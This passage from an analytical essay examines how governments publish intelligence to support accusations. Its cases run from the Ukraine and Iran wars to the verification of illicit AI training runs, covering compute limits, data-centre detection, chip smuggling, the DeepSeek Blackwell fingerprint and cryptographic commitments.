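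Russian officials dismissed the warnings as hysteria. The Washington Times (2022) reported that others complained Washington was exaggerating the danger and making diplomacy harder. On 5 February the Boston Globe's editorial board had argued that scepticism about American intelligence was essential after Iraq. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, a peer-reviewed article on the releases, traces French and German doubts to past intelligence failures. The French and Germans could see the troops themselves, so their disagreement with Washington was about Russia's intentions, on which they had to rely more on American judgment.

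Russia's invasion of Ukraine confirmed the American warning a week after Blinken spoke, and this time nobody needed inspectors or captured files to check it. Vladimir Putin had held a televised meeting of his security council three days before the invasion, and he claimed that he was protecting people from genocide. Missiles struck cities across Ukraine and troops drove towards Kyiv.

Blinken's forecast was a good but imperfect test of his claims about Russia's plans. He listed so many possible pretexts for an invasion that Russia could hardly avoid matching one of them. He accepted that peace would prove his predictions wrong and said he would gladly take the criticism, but he also said that peace would mean Russia had changed course. Outsiders could not easily have told a cancelled invasion from one that Russia had never planned, so peace would not have refuted his claims as clearly as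 an invasion would confirm them. He said nothing about how well the Russian army would fight, and it failed to take Kyiv.

The releases did not deter Putin. An NDU Press publication describes them as "decidedly successful" in starting to mobilise the allies for a collective response. That is plausible, but the invasion would have united most of the allies anyway, and it is hard to say how much the warnings sped up their response. A War on the Rocks article published just after the invasion noted that releasing intelligence early could stop a false story from taking hold but put sources and methods at risk. How much the releases harmed the American and British agencies is not public.

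### The war with Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the opening attack killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government had given no presentation like Powell's and published no dossier. Its reasons for attacking had changed over the previous weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny*. In January, President Trump threatened strikes over Iran's killing of protesters. He then tried to end Iran's nuclear and missile programmes through negotiation, and later spoke of its decades of attacks on Americans. Shortly before the war, officials cited what they called troubling intelligence.

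Part of that intelligence concerned missiles that could reach the United States. Officials said Iran was developing them and that new information showed its intention to build them. Some of this information came from a ship that American special forces had boarded in the Indian Ocean in December, seizing military-related cargo being shipped from China to Iran. A lawmaker who knew the assessments said there was no evidence Iran was close to success. Recent American assessments had concluded that Iran could not develop dozens of such missiles for at least a decade. Jeffrey Lewis, who had counted the reactor tubes in the al-Kibar photographs, thought Iran had the necessary knowledge but would need at least two or three years to build a single missile.

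The cargo was physical evidence, and Iran and China knew that the Americans had taken it. Showing it to independent missile engineers would have revealed little about how the Americans had found the ship. The engineers could have judged whether the parts were suitable for a missile, though not how soon Iran would have one.

On the day the bombing began, a senior official told reporters that one reason for it was the risk of a pre-emptive Iranian attack on American forces in the Middle East. A few days earlier, officials had described this risk to the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence. Democrats familiar with that briefing said the risk was conditional: Iran might hit American bases if Israel attacked Iran first. Senator Mark Warner, who had attended, said there was "no imminent threat to America" that justified the war. The next day, administration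 officials dropped the claim that Iran would strike first.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the revised version on the Monday. She said Washington knew that Israel was going to strike and that Iran would then attack Americans, and that the president would not wait for that attack. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also called the threat "imminent". This argument comes closer to pre-emption than the claims about future missiles, but the expected Iranian attack would have been retaliation for a strike by America's own partner. Other officials gave a purely preventive reason, saying it was better to act while Iran was weak and before it got near a long-range missile or revived its nuclear work.

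Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, had said in February that Iran was "probably a week away" from material for a nuclear bomb. Iran had uranium that a working plant could enrich to weapons grade in roughly that time, but it appeared to have no such plant after American and Israeli strikes hit its three main nuclear sites in June 2025. It would also have had to recover the uranium, probably under observation, and then build a weapon. Leavitt answered that the United States had assessed that Iran was trying to rebuild what the strikes had destroyed. Even if that was correct, a country still trying to rebuild its plants would not be a week from having bomb material. Officials did not share intelligence with lawmakers to support their nuclear claims.

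Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, denied that the justification had shifted and said "the intelligence has not changed". Michael Singh, who worked on the Middle East in George W. Bush's White House, thought the explanations were inconsistent and often inaccurate but did not believe the administration had set out to mislead. The changing explanations made it hard for anyone outside the government to know which claim to test, though they don't show that every claim was false.

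Some supporters of the war also objected to how the administration had argued for it. Cook (2026), in *A Retired Special Forces Colonel Says the Case for the Iran War...*, fully backs military action against Iran but thinks the president should have made a factual public case first, and compares him unfavourably with the leaders of 2003, despite their flawed intelligence. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, blames the president's decisions at each stage, not the analysts. Powell's case was at least detailed enough for inspectors to find some of its errors before the invasion, while the claims about Iran gave critics much less to check.

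### What made some claims easier to judge

Specific details are useful only if someone else can check them. Powell's account of the mobile laboratories gave many details that hardly anyone on the Council could check. The December forecast about Ukraine was no more detailed, but satellites and journalists could follow the troops.

A date helps for a similar reason. Blinken's prediction was for the "coming days," so his listeners would soon know whether it was right. The claims about Iranian missiles had no such deadline, and estimates ran from two years to more than ten.

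A successful preventive strike also destroys the means of checking the forecast that justified it. If Iran never builds a long-range missile, supporters of the war can say that the bombing stopped it, and critics can say that Iran was never going to build one. Outsiders can still test a government's claims about the past or present, such as what was in a ship's hold or whether an enrichment plant exists. A government that wants others to believe its forecast would therefore do well to show them evidence for those claims.

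The accuser's record matters most when listeners can't check anything else. In 2013 few people doubted that an attack had happened in Syria, but they were suspicious of the secret evidence about who had ordered it. In 2022 doubters questioned American claims about Putin's plans, not the number of his troops. The Americans were right both times, at least about the central claim, but that didn't help them while people were deciding whether to believe them.

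### What experiments show about persuasion

Opinion polls can't easily show whether a release changes minds, because other events happen at the same time. The small rise in American support for war after Powell's speech may have come from the speech or from other news at the time. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers, so a difference between the groups must come from the information or from chance.

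In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) ran such an experiment in October 2024 with 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa. They chose these countries because the governments there side firmly with neither the West nor Russia. One group read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine. A second read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for such crimes, and a control group read neither.

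On average, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support measures such as sanctions. The ICC's accusation mostly shifted opinion in the intended direction, but the shifts were often too small to rule out chance.

Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with a simple model. A listener starts with some probability *p* that the accused is guilty. She also remembers the accuser being right *a* times and wrong *b* times. After hearing the accusation, she should put the probability of guilt at

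*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If her estimate starts at 50 per cent, an accusation raises it to 75 per cent when she thinks the accuser is right three times out of four. If she thinks the accuser is right only one time in four, her estimate falls to 25 per cent, because she takes the accusation as a sign that the opposite is true. If she thinks the accuser is right half the time, her estimate doesn't change.

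Her opinion of the accuser changes as well. If she initially thinks guilt is only 20 per cent likely and expects the accuser to be right 75 per cent of the time, the accusation raises her estimate of guilt to about 43 per cent but lowers her estimate of the accuser's accuracy to about 69 per cent. A surprising accusation can therefore reduce trust in the accuser, even if it is true, until something confirms it. In the experiment, American accusations reduced trust in the United States and ICC accusations increased trust in the court.

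The model leaves out the photographs, which were the most important thing about al-Kibar. Respondents read an accusation without evidence for it, and they considered sanctions and aid, not bombing. The result still supports sending intelligence through an inspectorate when the accuser is widely distrusted, which is close to what Chaudoin and Lim recommend. They also review a study which found that accusations from the wronged country had weak effects because people thought it less credible. Another study they review found that an accused state's replies reduced the wish to punish it, and that rebuttals from international organisations undid some of that effect.

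*Denying the Obvious* reached a similar conclusion about denials from three experiments in which Americans read about an attack by Iran or Qatar on American merchant ships. All of them saw evidence of who was responsible, but some read that the attacker had admitted it and others that it had denied it. Those who read a denial were less keen to escalate. A denial like Syria's in 2013 may therefore be worth making even when the evidence is good.

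*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples, in which messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named ones. People seem to have inferred from the anonymity that the operation was succeeding. Officials also briefed reporters anonymously about al-Kibar in 2008, Ghouta in 2013 and Ukraine in 2021, but they were trying to establish facts. People may trust an anonymous official less on a disputed fact than on the success of a mission.

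Visible redactions can do harm. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, and two of his former students gave people documents that corrected a conspiracy theory. Some copies had black boxes added between the words, but the boxes covered nothing, so everyone read the same text. Nyhan (2016), in *New Monkey Cage*, uses this research to explain why withholding parts of government documents is so often counterproductive. His example is the 28 pages on Saudi Arabia that the American government kept out of a congressional report on the attacks of September 2001, which fed years of talk of a cover-up. A summary that omits the sensitive parts without marking the gaps may cause less suspicion than a document full of black boxes, but it also hides how much is missing.

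No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether releasing intelligence increases support for force. Researchers could do so fairly easily by showing some people an accusation and others the same accusation with the al-Kibar photographs or the Ghouta summary, then asking both groups whether they support force. Until someone does, claims that releases win support for war rest mostly on polls and the impressions of people involved.

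The evidence about the Iraq war's lasting effect is also mixed. The parliamentary debate and the European doubts of 2022 show that the war made people suspicious of intelligence. But *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025), a review of American opinion data, found that growing scepticism about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had not undermined support for an active foreign policy, and that support for humanitarian action remained strong. Americans may have learned to distrust arguments for war based on intelligence more than the use of force itself.

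### Publishing intelligence to put pressure on a rival

A government may also publish intelligence to influence the state it exposes. Riemer and Sobelman studied two such campaigns in *Coercive Disclosure* (2023). From 2017 Israel repeatedly publicised Hezbollah's efforts to manufacture missiles, and in September 2019 the Israeli army identified what it said was a missile factory in Lebanon. The target and its neighbours learn from such a disclosure that someone is watching the site and may bomb it. Israel's presentation of the Iranian archive in 2018 was a more famous example.

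Their other case is Turkey's campaign after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. Turkey had a recording of the killing and shared a transcript with other intelligence services, but never published the audio. CNN broadcast extracts from a non-Turkish source who had seen a translation. Saudi Arabia at first denied the killing but admitted it within three weeks. Turkey's evidence worked even though the public never heard the recording, probably because other governments could examine enough of the evidence to know that the denial was false.

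Riemer and Sobelman conclude that such pressure can fail, or succeed only in part, against a determined opponent or one that doesn't mind bad publicity. Two case studies can't show how often it works. In the Israeli case it is also hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of the air force behind it. In a separate article, *Official Public Intelligence Disclosure as a Tool of Foreign Policy*, Riemer calls disclosure useful before open warfare begins but "not a silver bullet".

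The United States used the method again in 2023, when it feared that Serbia was preparing to invade Kosovo. According to Time, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, approved a request to publish some of the intelligence on the Serbian build-up, and his staff edited the details to hide the sources. Serbia pulled back some of its troops within days. It had much weaker forces than Russia and far less at stake than Russia had in Ukraine, so it could retreat more easily once the build-up was public.

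## What evidence of an illicit AI training run would look like

In late November 2026, no international agreement limited the training of AI models, so no government could yet accuse another of breaking one. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that they did not put this in a written statement. President Trump opposes any global regulation of the technology.

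The limits have to come from proposals instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI chips.)

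This is a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### The size of a run

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft's limit, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The chips together must do about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can do almost 10^15 per second at its best, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other. If each one averages 4 × 10^14, the developer needs about 290,000 chips.

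*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the power use of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 per cent, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the upper end, 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run draws about 400 megawatts, half the average consumption of the city of San Diego.

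The table compares this run with the same run split over ten sites and with a run at the limit in the MIRI draft. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate that 16 chips cost about $500,000.

| A 100-day run | Chips | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations at one site | 290,000 | 400 MW | $9 billion |
| 10^27 operations, at each of ten sites | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
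| 10^24 operations at one site | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million |

Whether a violation is easy or hard to see therefore depends mostly on where negotiators set the limit. A site using 0.4 megawatts is one of tens of thousands. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and notes that large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and supermarkets have a similar steady demand. At that scale, an outside observer can't identify a data centre by its power use.

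The 16-chip rule is meant to help with this. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so a cheater who wanted to finish sooner would need many more. Inspectors who found 290 chips in an unmonitored building would not have to prove what the chips were doing, because having them there would already break the agreement.

Splitting the larger run over ten sites makes each site less conspicuous. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and there are probably more, since the estimate misses many in China and many that belong to private companies. But the developer still has to buy as many chips and as much electricity, and needs ten sets of builders and technicians, any of whom might talk.

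The sites also have to communicate, because each one trains on its own share of the data and they must regularly combine their updates to the model. If the model has a trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters, stored in two bytes each, a full update is about two terabytes. Sending one every minute would require a connection of about 270 gigabits per second, and sending one every hour would require less than 5. So the less often the sites have to exchange updates, the easier the run is to split and hide.

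For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research into decentralised training methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, that a developer trains a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. If that worked well, it would undermine checks that focus on AI chips.

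### Who can see what

| Trace | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and shipments | Sellers, shippers, banks and customs officers, and investigators who can demand their records | A lawful data centre |
| Buildings | Anyone who buys satellite images | A warehouse, a factory or an ordinary data centre |
| Power | The electricity company; anyone, in the case of new power lines | A metal smelter or a desalination plant |
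| Heat and cooling | Satellites with infrared cameras; anyone, in the case of cooling equipment outdoors | Ordinary computing, or another industry |
| Network traffic between sites | Network operators, and spy agencies that can tap cables | Backups, video or cloud services |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters and spy agencies | Permitted research |
| Logs of the run | Insiders and hackers | A run below the limit |
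| The finished model | Anyone, if the developer publishes it; otherwise insiders and thieves | Better methods that need fewer operations |

Recent American smuggling cases show how many documents a chip shipment can generate. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes some of the evidence in the indictment, including a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list for their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Exporters don't need a licence to send such servers to Malaysia, so these two documents are consistent with a legal sale. But prosecutors also have an e-mail in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian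 official that all 27 servers had gone to China.

If each server held eight chips, as is usual, this one order contained 216 chips, about three quarters of the number needed for the 10^24 run in the table. The whole alleged scheme would have supplied enough chips for roughly thirty 10^24 runs, but only about a thirtieth of the number needed for the 10^27 run.

Investigators can also check whether a buyer has enough data-centre space for the servers it bought. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, people now facing charges, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, allegedly sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a Bangkok company called OBON and shipped them directly to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers from genuine products to dummy servers to fool compliance officers. American officials think Nvidia should have noticed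 that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a "red flag". The missing space is good evidence that OBON didn't have the servers, but it doesn't show who was using them or for what.

Such inquiries are slow compared with the training run in the example, which would have finished in 100 days. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting chips, in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company on site that June, with help from Singapore's police. The department and federal prosecutors later described the case in a joint statement but still announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

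Satellites can detect a large site earlier, while it is under construction. Once it is running, an infrared camera may show that its temperature hardly changes through the day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings. The paper suggests that cooling equipment may be the best clue.

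A determined cheat could also hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a developer could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would probably spot the construction if inspectors were also tracking the supply chain. The hardware would be much easier to maintain in a disused mine. The easiest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Power use might still give such a building away, because a warehouse would not normally use as much electricity as a smelter, but the accused state's own electricity company would have to hand over the figures.

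### What outsiders can already measure

Epoch AI finds large data centres through company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images, building permits and sometimes drone or thermal pictures. If it knows how many chips a site has, it estimates the site's power use by multiplying that number by the power each chip needs. Otherwise it uses the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80 per cent of the time, its estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

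As of the 6 November 2026 update, the largest site was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824. These figures cover computing equipment but not cooling. Measured the same way, the 10^27 run needs about 290 megawatts, so New Carlisle could host three such runs at once.

Public methods work in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, with an estimated 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure for Nvidia's chips. The 10^27 run would need about 600 megawatts before cooling on hardware like this, so a country with less efficient chips would find it harder to hide.

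Epoch AI's data have large gaps, however. They include only sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and Epoch AI warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Each of the ten sites in the example would need only about 29 megawatts for its chips. At the end of March 2026 the dataset covered about 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, or 26 per cent, by Epoch AI's estimate. The other 15 million would be enough for about fifty runs like the one in the example. Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites and doubts that it has missed many of them. Its data are therefore fairly good evidence against a very large hidden site, but poor evidence against several medium-sized ones.

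A run of a given size also becomes less conspicuous as the industry grows. In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed more than nine months for 10^27 operations. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since then.

### Training a model or serving users

A complete map of the world's data centres would not show what each one was doing, because developers use the same kinds of chips, buildings, power lines and cooling to train models and to answer users' questions. Many sites do both, and Epoch AI cautions that a data centre may split its capacity among many jobs.

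The reactor building at al-Kibar also looked ordinary from outside, but photographs of the interior revealed the reactor. Photographs of the inside of a data hall would not be enough to identify an illicit training run, because rows of servers look the same whether they are training a banned model or running a shopping site.

Electricity use might help reveal a training run. Chips in a large run work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas the power used to serve users varies with the time of day. The electricity company could look for this pattern at the meter, but an operator could blur it with batteries or by running other work alongside. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and they expect inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

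The best evidence would be the run's own records. A training log normally shows when the run started, how many chips it used and how much text it had processed. Researchers estimate the number of operations as six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) it has trained on. A log showing a trillion active parameters and 170 trillion tokens would therefore indicate a run of about 10^27 operations. Only an insider or a hacker could get such a log, and an accuser could forge one, as someone forged the letters about uranium from Niger.

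People who work on the run could also describe it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists the current scarcity of experts who can advance the most capable models as relevant to verification. If twenty of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, colleagues and spy agencies might notice. But such departures could also mean that the experts had joined a company that keeps its permitted work secret. A secret project would also need fewer people if AI systems take over more of the research.

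An unusually capable model would raise suspicion, but it is limited evidence of a large training run because training methods improve, and developers get more from the same number of operations every year. A developer can also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The finished model may be better evidence of the chips used to train it, as the argument over DeepSeek showed.

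### The DeepSeek accusation

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in early 2025 for models that rivalled some of the best American ones. The accusation against it in 2026 concerned American export controls, which apply to the sale of chips and not to training. The United States bars exporters from sending Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to China.

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips for its next model. Its unnamed sources said that shell companies had set up data centres in countries where the chips were legal, waited for the server makers' inspectors to approve them, and then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) quotes Nvidia as calling this "far-fetched" and saying it had seen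 no evidence for it. It also reports that DeepSeek denied the claim and said it was using Huawei chips and Nvidia's older H800s, but it doesn't quote or source the denial.

On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought that the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that might reveal them. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

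DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the facts. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Nobody outside the American government could test the claim at this point, and the only location disclosed was a region larger than France and Germany combined.

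DeepSeek released its V4 models in April and published their weights, the values that make up a trained model, which allowed outsiders to examine them. On 12 November a nonprofit group led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including both V4 models.

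The method relies on the random numbers that developers put into a model before training starts. The software generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their order in the model depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 cores, depending on the version. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost unchanged. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for one that reproduced those few.

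They then repeated the process on real chips for the smaller V4 model. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers they tested, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 failed. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek, or someone working for it, used a Blackwell chip to create the starting numbers. It is weaker evidence that the company trained the model on Blackwells, because developers can create the starting numbers on one machine and train on others, and it doesn't show where the chips were. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, noted that renting Blackwells in another country did not seem to be illegal for a Chinese company. The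 official's claims about Inner Mongolia and a breach of export controls therefore remain unproven. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), so American officials evidently took the rental route seriously.

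Outsiders had only partly checked the group's work by mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but he didn't name the researchers, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. The group had published its code, which anyone could run, but nobody else had repeated all the tests on physical chips. The public files also left out the larger V4 model. The companies had not commented.

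Satellite images would have been little help. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. That many chips would draw only a few megawatts, far too little for a public survey of large data centres to pick out. The fingerprint could be found only because DeepSeek had published the weights and, if the analysis is right, had left in one of the signs the official expected it to remove. Now that the method is public, a developer hiding an illicit run can replace those numbers before releasing a model, or keep the weights private.

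## How a state could show that evidence and protect its sources

The American official who accused DeepSeek in February 2026 gave reporters a conclusion and the name of a region. That protected the source, but nobody outside the government could check the claim. A government with evidence of an illicit training run could do better by finding public evidence for what its source had told it, or by showing its file to inspectors or experts from other countries. It could also publish a code computed from the file, so that when the file was safe to release, others could confirm it had not been changed. Or it could challenge the accused state to prove its innocence.

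Researchers have worked mainly on ways for a state to prove that it is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and how to verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind the report, thinks an ideal scheme would show that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The secrets researchers usually have in mind are the inspected state's models, data and code. A method that protects those may not protect the accuser's source.

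### Finding the same thing in public data

Suppose an informant reports a hidden cluster near a town. Analysts buy commercial satellite images of the area, including archived ones, and look for a new power line or rows of cooling units. They also search planning documents, job advertisements and customs records. The government then publishes what they found without mentioning the informant. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal used secret reports as "lead evidence" in much the same way.

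Anyone can repeat an analysis of satellite images and open sources, so it is the most verifiable evidence a government can offer. But it can show only that someone has put up a large building that uses a lot of power, and roughly when. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts these methods only as supplements to stronger ones, because a determined state could hide from them. Hiding carries risks, though. For example, a state that wants to build a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and the company's staff could talk.

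Public evidence can still expose an informant. If a government that has never shown an interest in a region publishes a study of one warehouse there, the accused state will wonder who pointed it out. The government can reduce this risk by surveying fifty similar buildings, including the warehouse, and publishing all the results.

Analysts may also see what they expect to see, as American analysts did in Iraq. To guard against this, an agency could mix the images with others of ordinary buildings and ask a second team that has not heard the tip which ones look suspicious. If the second team doesn't pick out the warehouse, the public case is probably too weak to publish.

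### Asking for a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is one that another state or the inspectorate can demand at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets its members demand one. The accused state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and let them in within 108 hours. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that others would demand one of it in return. An AI treaty would need similar deadlines and members more willing to demand inspections.

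The inspections would need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, and says its main limitation is the labour it takes. Labour matters less for challenge inspections, which concern a few suspected sites. Catching a state that is deceiving its inspectors is harder. The same paper describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The scale's creators say its highest levels are not yet feasible.

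The treaty determines what a visit can prove. Under the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule, finding the chips is enough to prove a violation. If a treaty limits only the size of training runs, inspectors also need records showing what the chips did.

From the request, the accused state learns that someone knew about the site, but not how. Once inspectors have found the chips, their report replaces the secret file as evidence, so nobody needs to publish the file. Inspectors will still need such files from states, because states are unlikely to let an international agency spy on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that spying by an agency would expose states to a new risk, whereas they already spy on one another.

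An insider could also go straight to the inspectors. The paper proposes whistleblower programmes in which a developer's employees regularly meet inspectors in person, can report anonymously and may earn a reward. Inspectors would then not need an intelligence service to vouch for the informant or rely on what a rival government chose to pass on. But a state that hides a whole project will not enrol its staff, so these programmes are more likely to expose cheating at declared sites.

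If the findings are unclear, the paper suggests that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

### Letting foreign experts see the originals

A government may not want to give its evidence to an inspectorate whose staff come from many countries, perhaps including the accused state's allies. It could instead give security clearance to a few specialists from countries with no stake in the dispute and let them study the originals in a guarded room. They would take no copies, and would sign a statement of which claims the evidence supports and how strongly.

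Reporters had to take on trust that the al-Kibar photographs connected the reactor to the outside of the building. Foreign engineers with access to every picture could have checked that connection and told the public whether it was sound.

The public would still have to trust the experts, who would see only what the accuser chose to show them and could not question the informant or visit the site. The accuser would therefore persuade more people if someone else chose the panel and at least one member doubted the accusation at first, as on the parliamentary committee that Julian Lewis proposed in 2013.

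Even a good panel may not convince the accused state's friends. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to join its investigation. They blamed a North Korean torpedo, but China and Russia did not accept the finding.

### Publishing a commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix the contents of a file on one date and reveal them later. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

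1. It puts the evidence into a digital file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the code somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. When it is safe, perhaps years later, it publishes the file with the random number.
4. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the codes match, the file is the one the government had on the earlier date.

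The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the address of a building, the accused state could hash every address in the country on an ordinary computer until one matched.

The code proves that the file existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. The forged letters about uranium from Niger would have passed this test.

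Publishing a hash is still useful, because people often suspect the accuser of adjusting its evidence afterwards. If the CIA had published a hash of its computer model of al-Kibar before Syria blew up the ruins, anyone could have checked in April 2008 that analysts had not changed the model to fit them.

A dishonest government could publish codes for ten different stories and later open only the code for the story that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the inspectorate could keep a public register of commitments, each with a one-line description, and require the government to account for all of them.

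The government can release its evidence in parts. It can hash each photograph separately, list the hashes and publish a hash of the list. Later it can release a satellite image and keep the informant's pictures secret. Computer scientists call an extended version of this a Merkle tree.

The accused state can learn nothing about the file's contents from the code, but it will learn from the announcement that a file exists, and it may start hunting for the leaker. Releasing an insider's photographs may also endanger the insider for as long as they live in the country. Until the government opens the file, doubters have only its word and the knowledge that it will look foolish if the evidence turns out to be weak.

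### The warhead test as a model

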